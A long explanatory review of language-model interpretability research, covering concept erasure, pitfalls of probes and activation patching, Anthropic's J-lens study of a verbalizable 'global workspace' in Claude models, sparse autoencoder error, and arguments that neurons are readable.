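They applied this to stored word vectors to remove the difference between words associated with men and words associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent. They concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

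That number depends more on the procedure than on how gender is represented. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing one well-chosen direction hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did.

*LEACE* (2023) proves a general result that explains this. By the usual training losses, no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class's average activation, so if these averages coincide, the probe has nothing to gain by using the activations. It is therefore enough to remove the differences between averages. Two classes have one such difference, and *k* classes span at most *k* − 1 dimensions. The method does this with the smallest possible change to the activations:

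*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *W* whitens the activations, *P* projects onto the directions in which the class averages then differ, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening.

Iterative projection takes more steps because a classifier's direction usually isn't the line between the class averages. Suppose two features each have variance 1 within a class and a correlation of 0.8, and the classes differ only in the first feature. The best linear classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second feature from the first to cancel their shared noise. Removing that direction leaves 62 percent of the gap between the averages, which the next classifier can use. Removing the line between the averages closes the gap in one step.

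Erasure therefore can't show how many dimensions a model uses for a yes-or-no concept such as truth. Cho and colleagues point out that removing one direction is always enough to erase such a concept, even if the model uses eight. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that this guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser and may fail on new data.

Erasing a concept from linear probes can also leave information that nonlinear classifiers can use. After the 35 rounds of projection, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy. Suppose, for example, that true statements lie at −1 or 1 along some direction, equally often, while false statements all lie at 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE removes nothing and a linear probe learns nothing, but squaring each statement's position along that direction separates true from false perfectly. The later layers of a transformer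 are nonlinear and could compute something similar.

Some methods try to remove the nonlinear traces too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) do this gradually in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* and track how much useful information is lost. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees that they remove the concept completely.

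### Concepts that need a plane

For a concept with many values, erasure can give a more meaningful count. The days of the week, which some language models arrange around a circle, are an example. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day *k* at

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

The first coordinate alone gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, but the two coordinates together distinguish all seven days and place Sunday next to Monday. Moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day. The averages for the seven days lie in a plane, so a linear eraser has to remove only two dimensions, whereas seven classes could need as many as six.

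Truth and polarity also span a plane, but one direction in that plane is enough to read truth in both affirmative and negated statements. No single direction in the circle's plane is enough to read the day. Removing one direction leaves half of the circle's variance, and a linear probe can still tell many of the days apart.

### How probes and patches mislead

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Ying and colleagues tested this by adding truth directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measuring the ratio of the probability of correct answers to that of wrong ones. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. The general direction may be a mixture of specific ones that helps a probe detect truth but plays no separate role in the model. However, the effects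 are small, and the test used only factual questions even though the general direction also reflects sycophancy.

Cho and colleagues got a clearer effect from a direction fitted to TruthfulQA. Steering along it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model moved the error rate between 61 and 52 percent, whereas random directions changed it by less than 1 percentage point. So at least some truth directions affect the output, though this doesn't show how much the model relies on them without steering.

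A probe can also learn the task itself rather than detect a concept the model already represents. The truth probes for simple facts had 1,116 training statements and 4,096 dimensions, enough to fit almost any assignment of true and false labels. Testing on new statements catches most of this, but if the same words appear in the training and test sets, a probe can still do well by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang raised this problem in 2019, as Yoo and Skapars recount. As a control, they gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Accuracy on the real task is informative only to the extent that it exceeds accuracy on the random one.

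Choosing the best layer can also inflate results. Vicidomini shuffled the labels within 45 pairs of true and false statements and repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of layer. The average score was 0.59, above the 0.5 expected by chance, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.66. The score with the real labels was 0.94, far too high for layer choice to explain, but a score of 0.65 from so few examples would be weak evidence.

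Patching avoids some of these problems because researchers change the activation and observe the output. They replace an activation's component in some subspace with the corresponding component from another input. If the output changes to match the other input, the subspace seems to carry the concept. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that this inference can fail because a patch can activate a normally dormant pathway.

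Suppose an activation contains two numbers, *c* and *d*. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to *d*, but it is always 0 on these inputs. Neither number carries truth to the output, so patching either one alone does nothing. Now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, taking the component from a false statement and putting it into a true one:

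(1, 0) becomes (0, −1)

The patch changes *d* from 0 to −1, which changes the output. The diagonal direction therefore appears to represent truth, although the model never uses it that way on normal inputs. A search for the direction with the largest effect could easily select this direction.

This casts some doubt on the lowest causal estimate of how many dimensions truth needs. Cho and colleagues searched for the subspace in which swapping components between correct and incorrect answers best flips the prediction. In five models, the best subspaces had between one and five dimensions. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the effect, but the swap could produce the same result by activating a dormant pathway, while the model's usual mechanism occupies other dimensions or more of them. One check is to remove the parts of the subspace that have no effect on later layers and repeat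 the swap. In the example, this leaves only *d*, and the effect disappears.

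## How much of its processing can a language model put into words?

The Claude models that researchers have tested can put less than a tenth of their processing into words, measured by variance. This small part largely determines a model's answer when it names something it has silently chosen, and it strongly affects answers that depend on an unwritten intermediate step. Fluent writing, line wrapping and simple classification mostly work without this part.

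*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from the model's vocabulary, whereas the studies of truth and refusal started from a concept and looked for its direction. Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found a direction for every token and measured how much of an activation these directions account for. The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory in which many specialised processes run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

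### A direction for every token

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the end of the network. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number of the final vector changes when the *j*th number of the earlier vector does. A change at one token can also affect later tokens, so each pair of positions has its own Jacobian. The researchers average them all:

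*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here ℓ is the layer, *t* is the position of the change, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 passages similar to the model's training text.

A model scores each token by multiplying its final residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding *W*. The product *WJ*(ℓ) therefore has one row per token. Each row is that token's J-lens vector, the direction that on average most raises the model's score for the token, now or later in the text. Reading an activation *h* involves computing *WJ*(ℓ)*h*, applying the model's usual normalisation, and listing the tokens with the highest scores.

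Averaging matters because a direction can affect a word's score for reasons specific to one context. Suppose one direction raises the score for "soccer" by 0.5 in every context, while another raises it by 2 in one context out of twenty and has no effect in the others. The second direction looks four times as strong in that one context, but its average effect is only 0.1.

Two older methods do something similar. The logit lens applies *W* directly, as if every layer used the same coordinates, and works well only in later layers. The tuned lens fits a linear map from each layer to the model's final prediction, so it tends to return the answer too early. On a prompt whose hidden steps were "color", "Mars" and "red", the J-lens returned all three in order, while the tuned lens returned "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network. The J-lens recovered more of the known intermediate steps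 than either method on all six kinds of prompt tested, and averaging over just 10 passages was enough to beat both.

### Many directions, few at a time

Together, the J-lens vectors may span the whole residual stream, but the J-space is narrower. It contains only activations that are weighted sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. *k* is usually 25 or less.

For example, if a plane has three word directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and *k* is 1, the J-space is three rays from the origin. The rays span the whole plane, but nearly every point lies off them. The J-space part of the activation (1, 1) is the nearest point on a ray, (1, 0). The remainder is (0, 1), and each part has half of the activation's squared length.

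This remainder still has a projection of 0.87 on the word direction at 120 degrees. It falls outside the J-space part only because the rule allows one word at a time. Real remainders may also contain content that the model could put into words.

The J-space is therefore close to a small linear subspace only in roughly the first third of the network, where the J-lens readouts are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through, the J-lens vectors span most of the residual stream, and their readouts correspond to concepts relevant to the task. In the last few layers, the readouts become predictions of the next token.

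The start of the middle band doesn't seem to be an artefact of the J-lens, because it also shows up in a measurement that doesn't use the lens. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, it jumped from one country to the other once the proportions crossed some threshold. This doesn't settle whether the early layers also contain content that the model could put into words but the lens can't read.

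### Twenty-five vectors, perhaps six ideas

To measure how much of a model's activations J-lens vectors account for, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these vectors and, as a baseline, from an equally large set of random directions. In the middle layers, after about 25 J-lens vectors in the median case, adding another was no better than adding a random direction. These 25 vectors explained at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what the random directions explained.

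The 10 percent figure depends on the vocabulary and on how variance is counted. In an extension called the oracle lens, one model proposes whole phrases and another converts them into directions. Combinations of these phrases explained 31 percent of the variance in Haiku 4.5 after whitening, which makes all directions count equally. This can't be compared with the 10 percent, because it comes from a different model and doesn't subtract the variance that random directions would explain. But if Claude has a few inert directions with very high variance, as GPT-2 does, the 10 percent would understate how much of the useful content can be put into words.

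Twenty-five active vectors also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words appear together. After the model had read only "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To better estimate the number of ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were among the top 25 tokens in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present, however long the list became. At a single layer, only one or two were. When the words all came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model was presumably representing the category, which activates the vectors of all its members. When a list of animals switched to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals.

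Dehaene and Naccache (2026), the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, think 25 is too high. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they point out that several tokens may describe one object, and that most estimates of human working memory are only three or four items. Their essay is one of three that Anthropic invited, published together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In another of the three, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, writing for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, argue that the true capacity could be higher, because the count leaves out concepts that have no token of their own. Both objections are sound, and neither 25 nor six is a firm estimate.

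Calculations seem to take up more room in the J-space than concepts. While copying an unrelated sentence, the model held citrus fruits and farm animals in the J-space at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When the second task was instead to calculate 3² − 2, both tasks appeared in the J-space at the same token 9 percent of the time, compared with the 29 percent expected by chance. The answer also appeared in 72 percent of trials instead of 95 percent.

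### Swapping one part of a concept

In the simplest causal test, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the readout. They then exchanged the activation's coordinates on the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby". If the matrix *V* contains the two vectors, *c* the coordinates and *c*′ the same coordinates in reverse order, the new activation is

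*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*)

The model answered "Rugby". This shows that the word directions can control the answer, but another direction for rugby might have worked just as well.

So the researchers built concept vectors without using the lens. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before it replied, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Finally, they repeated the swap with each part separately and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

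The researchers ran a similar test on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken step from other prompts that implied the same thing. The J-space part of the vector accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance. They counted a swap as a success if the new answer ranked first.

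| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the researchers rescaled the two parts to the same length. The J-space part has 6.5 percent of the squared length, or about a quarter of the length, so rescaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the rest. The 59 and 5 percent figures therefore compare the parts at equal strength, not at the strengths they have in the model.

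A related experiment largely resolves this concern. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the J-space part of a concept to the activations for the user's message, the model reported the concept nearly as often as when they added the pure J-lens vector. When they added the rest of the concept instead, the model rarely reported it, even at several times the strength.

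The rest matters more for reasoning. It changed 28 percent of the answers, nearly half as many as the J-space part. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values, which suggests that the rest works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place. If the J-space still contains "China" while the rest contains "France", an answer about China shows only that the J-space overrides the rest when the two conflict. The rest might still affect the answer if the J-space were empty.

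Swaps also work much better for some concepts than others. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in questions that used it in different ways, such as asking for a country's capital or its language. The answer changed correctly in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with numbers. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words.

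Arithmetic gives some support to both explanations. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appear in the readout in that order, and swapping 21 or 42 changes the answer as it should. Swapping the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. The "× 2" appears as "doubled", which is in the vocabulary, but "plus 7" has no equivalent word there and only partly shows up.

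Gurnee and colleagues traced influences on the answer backwards through the layers and found that most of the influence passed through the remainder rather than through J-lens vectors. This is consistent with the swap results, because a swap tests whether one part can redirect an answer, while tracing counts everything that helped to compute it.

### What works without it

The model can often do a task without using the J-space, even when the relevant word is in it. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, with four kinds of task. They replaced the language's name in the J-space with another, such as "Spanish" with "French".

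- When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French.
- When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.
- When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.
- When asked whether the passage switched languages partway through, it still noticed an inserted French sentence.

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. A word's presence in the readout therefore doesn't prove that the model is using it for the current task.

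The model sometimes uses information that doesn't appear in the readout. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has written. It broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases, but the count entered the J-space only when the researchers asked for it.

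The model can also represent a property in two ways that disagree. When the researchers told it to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the readout. A probe for Python code that excluded the J-space part hardly responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. An overseer who read only the words could mistake what the model was told to imagine for how it had classified the code.

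The researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a band of middle layers, to see what depends on the J-space as a whole. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that it could still output them. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only by activating dormant pathways, because removing a dormant direction would have no effect on ordinary inputs.

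Several other tasks were almost unaffected:

- answering multiple-choice questions
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical
- picking the odd one out
- finding an answer in a passage

Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at summaries, translations, analogies, sonnets, simple ciphers and trivia questions, and did worse on them than an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced the unspoken ones.

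Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a split between automatic and flexible processing, but the trivia result doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models*, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Another difference is that the tasks the model could still do let it choose from a few options or copy from the text, whereas the tasks it failed mostly require it to produce something new.

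The ablation may have produced the trivia result by deleting the answers themselves. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains in his invited commentary that a model reading "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" looks up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before it needs the answer. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word at that point, so the rule that spares likely next tokens wouldn't protect it. If the ablation did delete the answers, the result doesn't show that recalling a fact requires flexible reasoning.

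The researchers also suggest defining a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need it would then be true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. In one case that is hard to guess, they gave the model a sentence that implied France without naming it, and ablated the "France" vector in the earlier part of the middle band. The model could still name the country when asked, but when asked to name a different country, it said France about five times as often as before the ablation.

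### How much of this is built in?

The J-space's special role in naming things follows partly from how the researchers found it. They chose each J-lens vector for its effect on a word, so it isn't surprising that changing the vector changes which word the model says, or that changing other directions by the same amount has less effect. It is more surprising that the same vectors affect reasoning, since the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee this. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" makes the model say "6", the number of legs an ant has.

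Nanda's explanation is that many parts of a network use a concept such as basketball, so it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. One common use of a concept is to say its name, so the shared direction tends to line up with the one that produces the word. On this view, the lens finds an approximation of the model's working memory, and the vocabulary is just a convenient way to find it.

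A less interesting explanation is that the "ant" vector already contains some of the "6" vector. In that case, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. But when Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined. He doesn't think this explanation is likely, but his results on those prompts don't rule it out.

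The claim that the J-space is a single shared workspace has weaker support. One piece of evidence is that, in the middle layers, the next processing block amplifies J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions. Butlin and his co-authors respond that a method that selects directions with large effects will find influential ones even if each acts through a separate mechanism. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but they don't yet accept that these form a unified stream.

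The best evidence for shared mechanisms comes from an experiment on attention heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers selected the 1 percent of heads in the middle layers that most selectively copy J-lens vectors. The model normally reported an implanted concept 54 percent of the time. Ablating these heads reduced that to 9 percent, while ablating random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it. Butlin and his co-authors find this inconclusive because the heads were selected on average scores and might each copy only fragments of the J-space.

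A useful further control would be to swap concepts within an equally small set of directions that affect the output just as strongly but have no connection to individual words. If those swaps redirected reasoning equally well, words would have no special role.

### What the lens can't name

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. When the unspoken step in a question was photosynthesis, it returned only the fragment "phot". The researchers built a second tool, the template lens, from passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words, and it returned "photosynthesis" in full. Using the template lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven also changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German, while swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. The J-lens did much worse as concepts grew from one token to four, but the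 template lens did about equally well at every length. The template lens tends to jump ahead to the answer, among other faults.

The J-space as measured leaves out some things the model can put into words. Most features that sparse autoencoders find also lie outside it, though many of these features relate to syntax and formatting.

Even for concepts with a token, the readout might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues also report that some readouts make no sense to them, and they haven't measured how often this happens. Such a readout could be noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something meaningful that people fail to recognise. Nanda's team may have found an example of the last in Qwen. Chinese characters for "what does this mean" appeared while the model processed ambiguous sentences, and early tests suggest that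 these characters affect how it interprets the sentences.

Nanda expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses in audits, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives. He is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory, but not of every detail about its structure, and he thinks some of those details may not generalise to other models. Anthropic has released its code and a demonstration on open models, so others can check this. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know how the J-space changes with model size, so the share measured in Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for more capable models.

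## What lies in the remaining directions?

Most of what researchers have identified in the remainder is mundane, such as grammar, page layout and bookkeeping for computer code. They have read only part of it, though, and no one has measured how the rest divides up. It could contain any mixture of these:

- content that people can name but rarely look for, such as a word's part of speech or its position in a line
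- content that people could name, but that nobody has yet read
- structure that the model uses and that has no human name
- noise, and artefacts of the method that researchers used to split up the activation

Reading more of a model's representations would leave less content unread, but it wouldn't by itself provide names for structure that people have no concept of. Noise and artefacts contain nothing for an overseer to find, although they can look like unread content or unnamed structure.

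### Grammar, layout and bookkeeping

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the J-space, also uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine what lies outside it. The researchers passed each SAE feature's direction through the J-lens and measured how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens. A feature for numerical limits had a sharper peak than 99.9 percent of the others, with "limit" at the top in several forms and languages. The researchers excluded any feature whose top ten J-lens tokens included the next token in more than 10 percent of its strongest activations, because they took such features to drive the next word rather than represent an idea. The remaining J-space features made up at most about 15 percent of the dictionary at any layer.

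This 15 percent is a share of dictionary entries, so it isn't comparable with the 10 percent of variance that J-lens vectors explain. In the second half of the middle layers, the aligned features fire less often than average but more strongly when they do.

The features with the flattest scores are mostly about syntax and the surface of the text. One tracks the loop variable in code that counts down, another the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third the section headers of academic papers. People can name all of these, but the tokens that the lens linked to them were unrelated to their apparent meaning. A model needs such features to write correct text, but few overseers would think to look for them.

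Gurnee and colleagues support this description with representative examples rather than a count. One of their dictionaries had a million features, of which roughly 850,000 didn't qualify for the J-space. If only 1 percent of those represented something an overseer would care about, that would be 8,500 features. Some of the excluded features surely represent abstract ideas, since a concept with no token of its own, such as photosynthesis, may not produce a sharp peak either.

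Other tests confirm that the model uses low-level content without the matching word entering the J-space. A past-tense sentence raised the reading of a tense probe by six standard deviations, even with the probe's J-space part removed, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The model also wrote "colour" when continuing a passage in British spelling, though words for the dialect appeared at few or no positions in the readout. Those words appeared at several positions when the model was asked about the dialect.

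The remaining directions are enough to predict much ordinary text. Ablating the strongest J-lens vectors while the model read documents like those it was trained on changed its predictions little at most positions. Where the predictions did change, they usually stayed fluent but became generic. In one case, the ablated model lost the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, which the intact model had worked out.

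Later layers also seem to use features outside the J-space less widely. The next processing block amplified the features most aligned with the J-space more than any others, and the least aligned half about as much as random directions. But a feature can matter a great deal even if only one part of the model uses it.

### An accounting for one token

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured how much of an activation a typical interpretation covers. Munigety gave GPT-2 prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the activations at the last token of 2,000 such prompts. As the interpreted part, Munigety took fifteen features that fired strongly when a particular name was the answer and weakly when that name was the repeated one.

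| Part of the activation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Fifteen features for names | 30.7% |
| The other 1,009 features | 69.0% |
| What the SAE fails to rebuild | 0.3% |

Someone who interprets this activation as "the answer is Mary" has therefore described less than a third of it. Munigety suggests that the rest may represent the place, the object, the sentence structure or properties nobody has anticipated.

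Unanticipated properties are unlikely to account for much in this experiment. The prompts were built from 16 names, 7 places, 7 objects and 2 ways of ordering the names, for a total of 23,520 possible prompts. All the variation in the activations must come from those few choices, although the model could combine them in ways that have no name. Most of the 69 percent could probably be interpreted but hasn't been, and a search for features that respond to places, objects and the repeated name might well have accounted for much of it.

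The 31 percent is also high for so few active features. Each name feature fires strongly only when its own name is the answer, so a typical prompt should strongly activate just one or two of the fifteen. An average prompt activates about 87 of the SAE's features in total, so one or two of them provide nearly a third of the variance. Even choosing the single largest feature separately for each prompt explained only 25 percent.

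The fifteen features' causal share is much smaller than their share of the activation. Ablating all of them left the model right on 98 percent of prompts and reduced its average preference for the right name over the wrong one only from 3.71 to 3.33, measured in the model's raw scores. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task. A redundant pathway could lie in the other 69 percent of the activation, but attention heads in the next layer also copy the name from earlier in the sentence, so the model may instead have copied it again after the ablation.

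The near-perfect 99.7 percent wouldn't carry over to ordinary text, because this SAE only had to rebuild variations on one sentence.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE's reconstruction error is the original activation minus the rebuilt one. This error can be small as a share of variance and still affect the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replaced the activations at a single layer with the output of the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In a reply, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but cautioned that it is hard to convert the drop in performance to computing power accurately.

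Researchers usually scored SAEs in a way that hid this damage. They measured the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and compared it with the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. If the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 2.3 with the SAE and 12 with zeros, the SAE "recovers" (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2), or 97 percent, of the loss. But zeroing a layer damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, and a rise from 2.0 to 2.3 can be equivalent to losing a large part of the model's training.

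In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the SAE's error. A feature missing from the dictionary would leave an error of this kind, because the missing part is roughly the activation's projection on that feature's direction. The other half could come from the SAE's own mistakes, such as activating the wrong one of two overlapping features, or from content that isn't a sum of directions. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so enlarging the dictionary alone seems unlikely to remove the error.

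The unpredictable half also contributed to the rise in loss roughly in proportion to its size. This doesn't prove that it contains something the model needs, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction both removes what the SAE missed and adds the SAE's own errors, and either could make the predictions worse.

Gurnee reported in 2024 that an SAE's errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size, so the errors are not just random noise. Models such as GPT-2 respond far more to some directions than to others, so the errors could have this effect by lining up only partly with the most sensitive directions.

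More recently, Claflin proposed in *Feature Integration Spaces* that an activation encodes both which features are present and how they combine, and that a standard SAE is built to find only which are present. If this is right, a larger dictionary of the same type would still miss how features combine, however well it reconstructed the activation.

Tools that describe activations in sentences suggest that people could in principle understand much of the remainder. According to Munigety, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In large models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance, far more than J-lens vectors explain. But the descriptions also contained false claims about what the model had read, and further training didn't make these less common.

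The 60 to 80 percent may overestimate how much people can read, because the two models learn together and the second can learn to get information from a phrase that is false or means something else to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues raise this concern. Their own oracle lens guards against it by fixing the meaning of phrases before training the model that proposes them, but it reconstructs activations much less accurately.

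### Very large activations

A few very large activations can distort any of these shares. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that some models have a few coordinates up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones. These occur at particular positions, such as the first token, and hardly change with the input. Setting them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but fixing them at their average values made almost no difference, so the model needs them even though they carry almost no information about the input.

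They can still dominate the variance, because they are huge at some positions and absent at others. Imagine a model with 4,096 dimensions, of which 4,095 have a variance of 1. The last dimension is 1,000 at one token in every hundred and 0 at the others. Its variance is

0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900

so this one dimension holds 71 percent of the total. If a set of named concepts holds 20 percent of the variance in the other 4,095 dimensions, its share of the whole is only 6 percent. Leaving out the one unusual token in each hundred would bring the figure back to 20 percent without changing anything about the model.

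In such a model, a remainder of 94 percent of the variance would therefore come mostly from one constant that appears at the first token. Comparing variance shares between studies requires knowing whether the researchers removed tokens like this or rescaled the dimensions.

### Structure that has no name

A model can also track something precise that no word describes. Suppose a text depends on two hidden on/off switches. A model could predict what comes next by tracking the probabilities of all four combinations, which takes three numbers because the four probabilities must add up to 1. Or it could track only the probability that each switch is on, which takes two numbers.

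The shorter version loses information unless the switches remain independent given the text so far. The loss is large when two switches always match. If each has a 50 percent chance of being on, the shorter version implies a 25 percent chance for each of the four combinations, even though the switches are always either both on or both off.

The number of dimensions saved by tracking hidden variables separately grows quickly with the number of variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes, each of which takes two numbers to track. Tracking all five jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10. Each token stood for one of 432 combinations of outputs from the five processes, but nothing about the tokens revealed that they were combinations.

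Shai and colleagues found that small transformers learned to track five processes separately. By the end of training, about 10 dimensions held 95 percent of the variance in their activations, whereas tracking the processes jointly would have needed 135. A linear regression recovered the state of each process, and the five processes occupied perpendicular subspaces. A shortage of dimensions can't be the only explanation, because a model 480 dimensions wide gave similar results. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other in a way that separate tracking couldn't capture, the networks still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions only gradually.

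The researchers could read these subspaces because they had built the processes and knew which numbers to look for. Someone without that knowledge would find ten dimensions in the same network but not know what they represented. Searching through words wouldn't help, because no English word means "probably in the third state of the second process".

If large language models also keep separate variables in separate subspaces, researchers could look for one variable at a time and perhaps name it once they saw what it predicted. But the result comes from tiny networks and artificial data, and hidden causes in real text are rarely so independent. Game-playing systems offer more natural candidates for concepts that people lack.

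### Patterns that come from the method

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately used a standard analysis that ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, SAEs and even some causal tests can likewise yield plausible explanations of untrained neural networks with random weights.

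A random network still gives each token its own vector, so a label such as "fires on the word 'the'" could be accurate there, though an abstract label would be more suspicious. A sensible check on labels for the remaining directions is to run the same labelling procedure on a copy of the network with random weights and count the convincing labels. Méloux and colleagues argue more generally for testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

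Weak analysis tools can also make orderly structure look disordered. The best-known example of a neuron that seemed to mix unrelated concepts is one in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the researcher Nick Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

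### The case for readable neurons

That reinterpretation is part of a much broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), which proposes that people can understand most neurons in modern networks directly, without an SAE. A neuron here is a unit that computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream.

If this is right, nothing would be left over, because the residual stream can be split into the token's starting vector and what each attention head and neuron adds, with no reconstruction error. People would still have to understand each part.

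Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the opposite view. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and reports that at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. When the network had less room, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that it would pack unrelated things together.

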